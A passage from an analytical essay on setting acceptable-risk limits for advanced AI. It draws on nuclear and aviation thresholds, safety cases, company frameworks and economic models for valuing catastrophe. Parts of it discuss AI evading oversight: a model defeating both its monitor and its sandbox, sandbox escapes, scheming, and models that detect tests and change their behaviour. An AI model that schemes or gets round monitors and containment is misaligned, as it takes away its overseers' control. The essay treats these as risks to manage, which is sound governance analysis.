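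With a fixed limit, as with a capability threshold, the company commits itself before it has a finished model to sell. It can still choose its own methods, so the limit doesn't tie it to safeguards that may soon be outdated.

### When misalignment is acceptable

In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, European researchers in robotics and ethics, reach a similar view by considering robots that keep learning after people start to use them. They argue that nobody can fully align such a robot, because people disagree about which values to include and who may choose them, those values change over time, and no engineer can teach a machine every exception. Even a robot that matches human values closely may learn one behaviour that nobody would tolerate. They conclude that developers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, rather than try to make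 a system as aligned as possible. Under the paper's three conditions, the residual risk must be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Probability and severity matter most. Other relevant factors are the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm can be undone, what resources the system has, and whether many small harms could add up to a large one. A household robot might pass if it breaks a cup every week, but not if it very occasionally locks its owner in a burning house.

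Even a small risk needs a justification, because the people who bear it may not be the ones who benefit. A warehouse robot might endanger only a few night workers while the savings go to the owner. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish accepted risks from ethically acceptable ones, since people may put up with a danger because they know too little about it or have no alternative. The justification therefore depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.

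The third condition is needed because circumstances change. Playground equipment that was safe when a council installed it has started to burn children as summers have become hotter. Someone has to be able to review the original judgment and reverse it.

Van Lier and colleagues want alignment research to shift its priorities to methods that help people anticipate the range of things a system might do, even if they can't predict its next action. Dog owners manage this without expecting their dogs to share their values. The researchers also want developers to introduce robots in stages, for example in a museum or hospital before private homes, with the option of stopping at each stage. If a developer cannot credibly limit a risk, it should test more, narrow the conditions of use, strengthen the safeguards or keep the robot off the market.

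The paper contains no numerical limit, and it leaves systems based on language models to future work. Its staged approach resembles giving a new model to a few vetted testers first. That approach depends on being able to reverse a mistake, and a developer can't recall a model whose weights someone has stolen. Van Lier and colleagues also write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any model with even a slight chance of causing a catastrophe. A numerical limit avoids this problem by setting how low the probability must be. But the condition about justification covers something a numerical limit does not, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not the developer's customers and never agreed to the risk.

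### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, and operators must prove that their plants meet that standard. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how this works in several countries. American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million a year. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 a year. British regulators rely less on such figures and more on the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

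A country with a hundred reactors exactly at the American limits should expect core damage about once a century and a large release about once in 10,000 years. The containment building and other barriers must therefore hold in at least 99 of every 100 core accidents. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for how often a model attempts something seriously harmful and a much lower one for how often an attempt succeeds.

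According to Koessler and colleagues, a failure in American aviation that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that about a hundred different system failures could destroy an aircraft, and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

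No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from failures they can measure. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

### Writing a limit for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a possible risk limit for AI. A system would pose unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people were 1 in 10 million or more per year. The paper uses this figure to illustrate the method and does not recommend it.

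Under a single limit, an event that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills 10 million. Regulators in other industries therefore often set several limits, with lower probabilities for larger disasters. On a proportional scale, an event that kills a hundred times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator that particularly wanted to avoid enormous disasters could require it to be a thousand times less likely.

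The limit also has to apply to the right unit. If thirty models are in use and each is at the limit of 1 in 10 million a year, their combined risk is about 1 in 330,000 a year. A company could also divide one risky product into three models and claim a full allowance for each. Setting a total for the whole industry and dividing it would be better, much as aviation regulators divided their own total among possible failures. The regulator would also have to specify whether the limit covers a model's absolute risk or only the risk it adds.

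Someone then has to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues identify three difficult judgments: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgments.

A limit alone can also be too lenient. A developer whose model's risk is just below the limit could refuse to spend $1,000 on a measure that would halve the remaining risk. Many industries therefore combine a limit with the ALARP duty, as British regulators do.

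### What companies have adopted since 2024

Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for companies to base release decisions on risk limits alone. They recommended that companies choose a limit, work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and use those abilities as capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and that about twenty groups a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. Experts would estimate how much help from the model would raise a group's chance by that amount, and the company would set its capability threshold at that level of help. If risk estimates improved, the limit could play a larger part in the final decision.

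Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Other companies joined later, and twelve of the signatories had published frameworks when researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, assessed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria, with a quarter of the total score each for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

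Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall with known methods.

The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept. Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10% on this part, and none of the twelve combined a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI gave rough figures for what counts as severe harm, but not how likely that harm could be before it would refuse to release a model. xAI gave figures for certain attacks (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its misalignment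 levels, which it called exploratory. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that wrote more. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, who had also helped write G42's framework. The finding about probabilities is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

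Some of the frameworks have since changed. Anthropic now publishes estimates of some catastrophic risks, but it has not named a figure at which it would withhold a model. On December 1, 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* described OpenAI's call for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold. These are again limits on ability, and OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

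### The safety case

Companies in other industries write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit. Safety cases became popular after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older approach, which only required companies to follow set design rules. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, shown here with an invented example.

| Part | What it contains | Example for a coding agent |
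|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The conditions the system has to meet | A chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Reasons that together imply the system meets them | The agent cannot cause such an event alone, and the safeguards would stop anyone trying to use it for one |
| Evidence | Support for each step of the arguments | Tests of ability, attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards, and forecasts of later improvements |
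| Scope | The conditions under which the arguments hold | Vetted business customers, with the present monitors running |

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own framework and explain why a model that passes the framework's thresholds is safe enough. The scope of its case matters because a model may improve after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of such improvements and has to write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

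The easiest argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. AISI, the British government's AI institute, considered this sufficient for the models that existed when it began working on safety cases, but not for much more capable ones. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about hacking, since it has placed Astra at its Critical level. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to cause harm. In 2024 researchers from several organisations sketched a case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, the post announcing their work, acknowledged that the sketch lacked details a strong case would need.

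OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines for frontier training. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. But the guidelines make it harder for a training team to approve its own work. Senior leaders review each case after a colleague has written a dissenting report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and the head or vice-president of research can each veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the case in performance reviews. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

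OpenAI also wants the case to cover whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, and wants tamper-proof records of its agents' actions. These are sensible requirements, but the guidelines concern training rather than release, and the published descriptions contain no numerical limit that a case must meet. A reviewer can find flaws in the argument but has no agreed level above which the remaining risk is too high.

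### Demonstrating a very low probability

Critics of risk limits object that nobody can show a probability is as low as 1 in 10 million a year. If a developer runs a test *n* times without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. To show by testing alone that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in a billion tasks, a developer would have to run about 3 billion tasks without a disaster, and those tasks would have to resemble real use.

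Aviation engineers estimate very small probabilities by combining several larger ones, and an AI developer could try the same. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, its monitor misses 1 in 100 attempts, and its sandbox fails to contain 1 in 100 attempts. If the monitor and sandbox fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million per year.

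But failures of the monitor and the sandbox may not be independent. A hydraulic pump can't work out how to disable its backup, whereas a capable model might use the same knowledge to defeat both safeguards. If there is a 1% chance that it can get past both, the risk rises to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. The calculation then depends almost entirely on that 1%, which is a guess.

Supporters of limits can reply that a developer who doesn't know whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000 should withhold the model, because the public has good reason to object to its release. This argument is persuasive when the range includes risks that almost everyone would reject. It is less persuasive if the limit is so low that no evidence could show that a model meets it. For now, limits are more useful for rejecting models than for approving them, because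 a developer's own estimate may be well above the limit, but no estimate can reliably show that a model is below it.

### Whether a strict limit is a ban

Some limits would stop the most advanced models altogether. Anthropic's high-end estimate for the risk from novel biological weapons was about 0.2% a year. If that is right, and most of the risk comes from the company's models, they exceed the example limit of 1 in 10 million by a factor of about 20,000, which is too large a gap for ordinary improvements in safeguards to close.

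A ban may be the right result if the risk is that high. Otherwise, the objection is only to the number chosen, and regulators can choose a different one. The French and American limits for reactor failure differ by a factor of ten, and both countries have working reactors. A limit also applies to a release under particular conditions, so a model that fails as a public product might pass if only vetted customers can use it or if the developer removes its most dangerous abilities.

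A strict limit can do harm by keeping a beneficial model from the public. If a model would save 5,000 lives a year through better medicine and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths, it would cause one expected death a year, but a very low limit would still block it. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly weigh a technology's benefits when they decide how much risk is acceptable in other industries. For AI, this would mean setting a looser limit if the benefits are large, but a developer could not raise the limit later by promising more benefits from its own model.

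### The temptation to estimate low

A company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a risk estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main arguments against limits, and a safety case can make the problem worse. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* points out that people asked to build an argument for safety may reason towards the answer they want. In the example of the monitor and the sandbox, a team could bring the estimated risk much closer to the limit by lowering its guess at the chance that the model can defeat both from 1% to 0.1%, and few outsiders could prove the new figure wrong.

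Any standard that uses risk estimates, including ALARP, gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk. Without a fixed limit, they can also bias their judgment of how much risk is acceptable, which is even harder to check. A regulator could require a developer to use the high end of its estimated range and publish the assumptions that matter most. It could also check the estimates against smaller failures. Suppose a developer predicts one sandbox escape a year and has five. If its prediction were right, the chance of five or more would be less than 1 in 250, so it should raise its estimates for the rarer disasters that would begin with an escape.

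A dissenting report helps only if its author can write it without fear of retaliation. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Accounts of the dismissals differ, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's handling of them has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Employees who are afraid are less likely to tell a senior leader that a risk estimate is too low, particularly if a higher one would stop the run.

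## Whether a catastrophic AI risk can be costed

The British test works for an AI catastrophe only if somebody can estimate how much a safety measure lowers the probability and put a price on the deaths. A fixed limit on risk doesn't require the price, but it still requires an estimate of the probability. If nobody can estimate these numbers even roughly, neither a developer nor a regulator can show whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate.

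### How far the answer moves

The six-week delay discussed earlier costs $5.8 billion. If each life is worth $10 million, an accident that kills a million people costs $10 trillion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of the accident by about 6 in 10,000, because $5.8 billion is 0.058% of $10 trillion. With a disproportion factor of ten, a reduction a tenth as large would justify the delay.

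| Deaths | Loss at $10 million each | Break-even reduction, plain balancing | Break-even reduction, factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 58 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 6 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | $80 quadrillion | 7 in 100 million | 7 in a billion |

The largest of these thresholds is about 80 million times the smallest, and most of the difference comes from the size of the disaster, which the developer has to guess. The other inputs matter much less. Halving the value of a life doubles each threshold, and if the delay costs $1.2 billion, the thresholds fall by about a factor of five.

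No experiment can measure such small reductions in risk. A trial would need thousands of similar releases, half of them with the extra alignment work, and would have to compare how many in each half led to a catastrophe. In practice, the team sees that a model evades its overseers less often in tests and guesses how much that lowers the chance of a million deaths.

Suppose two team members agree that the flaw could at worst lead to human extinction. One thinks six more weeks of work would lower the chance by 1 in a million, and the other thinks 1 in a billion. At 1 in a million, the work averts $80 billion of expected harm, so the company must delay even under plain balancing. At 1 in a billion, it averts $80 million, so the company may refuse to delay even with a factor of ten. Neither has evidence that the other would have to accept. More research may not settle the disagreement soon, since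 Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A developer might hope to settle the matter with a careful argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this rarely works. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

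P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second half of the formula therefore comes to 1 in a million. This makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

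A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even in the hard sciences when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

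The closest precedent for a safety case about the end of the world comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up, physicists put the chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk the physicists reported.

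The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the physicists' safety argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless, though nobody knew that while the machine was running. For a later collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, one physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small mostly measures the physicist's confidence in the theory, because the chance that the theory or the calculation is wrong must be far larger.

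Correcting for the chance that a safety case is wrong can reverse a judgment of gross disproportion. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a billion, and six more weeks of work would halve it. The work averts $40 million of expected harm, and the company may refuse to do it. If the correction raises the chance to 1 in a million, the same work averts $40 billion of expected harm, and the company must do it.

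This assumes that the work would help even if the safety case is mistaken. Extra training judged by the same faulty tests might then do nothing, while an audit by people using different methods might help a lot. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend independent arguments that each cover some cases where the others fail.

A mistake in the report could also mean that the risk is lower than claimed, but an estimate of 1 in a billion could rise far more than it could fall. A small chance of error matters less for larger estimates. It would barely change Anthropic's high-end figure of 0.2% a year for novel biological weapons, which could be wrong in either direction. The possibility of error therefore counts mainly against developers who claim that their risk is negligible. It doesn't provide a reliable number to replace theirs, because the chance of catastrophe if their safety argument is wrong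 is itself a guess.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Better data may not resolve these disagreements. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes no finite amount of data is enough. He was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers that might be comparable.

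If losses follow a bell curve and an analyst knows how wide it is, extreme losses are rare enough to ignore safely. But people have to estimate the width from past events, and a record with few large losses could come from a narrow curve or from a wide one and good luck. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with "fat tails", on which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) gives the probability of an event more than three standard deviations above the average as 0.13% on a bell curve and 1.5% on one typical fat-tailed curve.

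An extra dollar matters more to someone who is poor. On a common assumption, which Weitzman uses in his examples, halving people's consumption makes their next dollar four times as valuable to them. Cutting their consumption to a hundredth of today's level makes it 10,000 times as valuable.

The problem comes from multiplying the probability of a disaster by the value of an extra dollar if it happens. Suppose consumption has a 1 in 100 chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before, but an extra dollar is a hundred times more valuable in it. Each therefore adds ten times as much to the total, which grows without limit. Society would be willing to give up any amount today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future. Cost-benefit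 analysis then can't determine how much to spend, because no measure that helps is too expensive.

Weitzman did not believe that anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he set a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies, and tied it to a value for the survival of civilisation. The amount is then finite but depends heavily on that value. If survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If survival is worth 100 times as much, close to the ordinary value of a statistical life, the formula gives about 33%, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two.

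### Nordhaus's reply and what survives

The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem depended on special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft of his reply, he pointed out that the total is infinite only if the tails are very fat, people are extremely averse to risk, or both.

He looked for evidence in economic disasters, such as wars and collapses in commodity prices, in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Sharp falls in output were common, but their frequency dropped quickly enough with size that the theorem would hold only if halving people's consumption made their next dollar at least 16 times as valuable. Economists usually find that people are less averse to risk than that.

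Nordhaus also objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Weitzman's original assumption implies that it should pay even if the chance of the asteroid arriving were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. Societies don't behave like this, and it's hard to see why they should.

His most useful point for AI is that the theorem contains no policies. An enormous expected loss from asteroids is no reason to buy a telescope that can't help deflect them. Similarly, one from AI doesn't by itself justify six more weeks of alignment work. The work has to reduce the loss, and a gross-disproportion test should be based on that reduction.

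The historical evidence is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary economic shocks. The countries in Nordhaus's record could trade with or receive aid from countries that were doing better. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no country would be left to trade or send aid, and nobody would be left to add the event to the data. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

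Later work supports a weaker form of Weitzman's argument. Real losses have an upper bound, which removes the infinity, but the result can still depend on outcomes that nobody has observed if the bound is high enough. According to Conte and Kelly, the evidence does not establish whether losses from climate change have fat or thin tails. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the extremes, though other assumptions, such as the weight given to the future, could also matter. Weitzman wrote in a 2011 article that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

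The loss from an AI catastrophe has a natural upper bound, the deaths of everyone alive, at least for people who don't count future generations. A developer can therefore put a finite number in the calculation, but it has little evidence for choosing the probability. Weitzman was less worried about asteroids because astronomers have records of past collisions, and less worried about genetically modified crops because a vast number of gene combinations have already arisen through evolution. Neither kind of evidence exists for AI systems more capable than people.

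### Several catastrophes at once

Even good estimates for each catastrophe would not be enough to set a government's budget. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost of doing so.

Suppose a country faces five catastrophes, and averting any one of them would be worth 30% of national income and cost 25%. Each project is worth doing on its own, but all five would cost 125% of income. Well before the money ran out, each project would leave people poorer, so paying for the next would hurt more. The country has to compare combinations of projects, because one that is worth its cost at today's income may not be after the country has paid for others.

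This is a serious problem for a government that plans to spend several percent of national income on AI safety, since the same money is needed to guard against pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't help a developer argue against a delay, because the $5.8 billion is about 0.02% of American output, too little to affect whether the country can afford to prepare for a pandemic.

A developer can still make the wrong decision by costing its dangers separately. If a monitor costs $3 billion and averts $1 billion of expected harm from each of four dangers, it fails plain balancing against any one of them, even though it averts $4 billion of expected harm in total.

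### What economists have calculated for AI

Some economists have costed extinction from AI despite these problems. In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones of Stanford asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Greater wealth alone is a weak reason to take that risk, because as people get richer, each extra dollar matters less and life becomes more valuable. But Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

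A person with 40 years left to live might gain ten more from better medicine. If only expected years of life matter, the person should accept up to a 20% chance of immediate death, because an 80% chance of 50 years also averages 40. The gamble is much less attractive if we also count the people who would never be born.

The comparison also assumes that the only choice is between this AI and no AI. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that extends Jones's analysis, also considers pausing to work on safety and getting growth from other sources. It finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. A six-week delay is much easier to choose than giving up AI, because it keeps nearly all the benefits.

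Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and works out how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with a rough formula:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that effectiveness is 0.01, meaning that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. An American life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, so the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. A risk of 1% is well below what many AI researchers expect. In a survey Jones cites, their median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

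In his full model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. Without safety spending, the risk of extinction is 1%. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The person discounts the future by 1% a year and places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year.

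| Change to the assumptions | Best annual spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Extinction would come after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
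| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

These figures are all above 5%, but they depend heavily on the assumed initial risk and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective. In either case, the first dollars buy so little safety that people would rather spend them on consumption.

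Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be more than $2 trillion a year. It was best to spend at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations, and nothing in 33%. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and it was best to spend nothing in only 13% of the simulations.

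The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. In the full model, 1% more spending lowers the risk by about 0.28% of its level, compared with 0.01% in the rough formula, which explains most of the difference between 15.8% and 1.8%. Neither estimate of effectiveness comes from measuring what safety research achieves. The range used in the simulations is also an assumption, so the 65% is a share of the cases Jones chose to consider, not the probability that large spending is justified.

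Jones makes a good case that large spending could be worthwhile even if extinction is unlikely and only people alive today are counted. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. But a society's total budget doesn't determine whether one developer should spend six more weeks on one flaw. That decision requires an estimate of what the six weeks would achieve.

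### Pricing the death of everyone

Regulators derive the value of a statistical life from small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Critics object that this value doesn't apply to a catastrophe. Few of those people would sell their lives for $10 million, and the world couldn't pay that much for each of its roughly 8 billion people, because the total of $80 quadrillion is roughly 700 times its annual output.

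This objection is weaker when the measure changes the probability only slightly. The six-week delay costs about 72 cents per person alive and, at the break-even point, lowers each person's chance of death by 7 in 100 million. The value of a statistical life is meant to describe this kind of exchange. The $10 million figure is American, however, and many people in poorer countries would pay less than 72 cents because they have less money. Giving every life the same value is a defensible moral choice.

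Adding up individual lives still leaves out part of the loss if everyone dies, because nobody would remain to rebuild and no future generations would be born. Weitzman thought the ordinary value of a life might be much too low for this purpose, and Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of future generations may be the greatest part of the harm. If ten future generations the size of today's population counted equally, the break-even point for the delay would fall from 7 in 100 million to about 7 in a billion, even without a disproportion factor.

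Counting every possible future person could require almost any sacrifice from people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on a principle that demands so much. They add that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A regulator could reasonably follow them and count only people now alive, while recognising that this understates the loss.

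Another problem is that economists often infer the value of a life from risks people accept voluntarily, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. A roofer is paid extra for the danger and can quit. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have been paid for the risk or able to opt out of it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. People may demand far more to accept a danger imposed on them than one they choose, and a disproportion factor allows for this only roughly.

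A catastrophe is also irreversible, whereas a company that delays a release can go ahead six weeks later with more information. A simple cost-benefit comparison leaves out the value of keeping that option open. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because some patients may die before a better treatment reaches them. Weitzman noticed a similar conflict in climate policy, where greenhouse gas emissions and large investments in clean energy are both hard to reverse.

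Most of these objections imply that $10 million per death is too low. They therefore weaken a company's use of the figure to refuse a measure more than a regulator's use of it to require one, because a delay that is worth its cost at $10 million per death is also worth it at any higher value. To justify refusal, the company needs a figure that is high enough, and nobody knows what that would be for extinction.

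### The risks that companies leave unnumbered

A risk should be counted even if it is hard to estimate. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes this argument against the policies that five AI companies had published by March 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI. They compare developing AI to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it will miss. They found that the policies concentrated on known dangers and made little or no allowance for unknown ones.

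Collman and colleagues' clearest example is AI systems that are extremely good at persuading people. In its policy, Anthropic recognised this danger but left it out of its commitments, saying that nobody yet understood it well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that Anthropic had not overlooked any way a model could pose substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company may set a danger aside if it can show that the risk is below some stated level, but that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small.

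They also object to wording that treats a company's judgment as a fact. A policy that describes safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk can only mean models the company believes pose one. Tests can miss an ability, so a policy should estimate how often this happens, but none of the five did.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests, the residual risk they will accept, and their reasons for each number. They accept that some numbers will be guesses, and want companies to update them as they learn more. They expect honest estimates to show that the work is too dangerous to continue, but a reader who expects the opposite has as much reason to want the figures.

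Anthropic's more recent risk estimates partly answer this criticism, but a single published number can itself create unwarranted confidence. For the reasons Ord and colleagues give, a company that reports a 1 in 10,000 risk should also say how likely it thinks its assessment is to be seriously wrong.

### Deciding without a reliable estimate

Defenders of costing respond to all these difficulties by arguing that a company still acts as if a catastrophe had a price even when it refuses to set one. Suppose the alignment team is right that six more weeks of work would avert 100 expected deaths, and the delay would cost $5.8 billion. If the company refuses to delay, it is valuing the prevention of each death at less than $58 million, and if it agrees, at no less than that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle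 disaster, notes that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities. When they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice, they have nothing better to use.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't improve the probability estimates. A company might refuse the delay because it puts a low value on life or because it doubts that the work would avert 100 deaths. Others can't tell which from the decision alone, but they can if the company writes down its numbers. Written numbers can also expose inconsistency, such as spending far more per expected death averted on preventing cyberattacks than on preventing misalignment.

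Some people would decide without using probabilities. One way to do this is a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This gives a clear answer if one option could end in extinction and the other could not. It is much less useful for deciding whether to do six more weeks of alignment work. If extinction is possible with or without the work, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin provides no reason to do the work even if it would make extinction less likely.

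Using a range of estimates is more practical. Suppose experts agree only that a measure would lower the chance of a million deaths by somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which would avert between $10 million and $10 billion of expected harm. A company should adopt a $5 million filter that removes weapons research from the training data even on the lowest estimate and with no disproportion factor. It would have to accept the $5.8 billion delay under plain balancing on the highest estimate, but not on the lowest, even with a factor of ten. A gross-disproportion test can therefore settle many arguments about cheap measures, but for expensive ones somebody has to decide which end of the range to act on.

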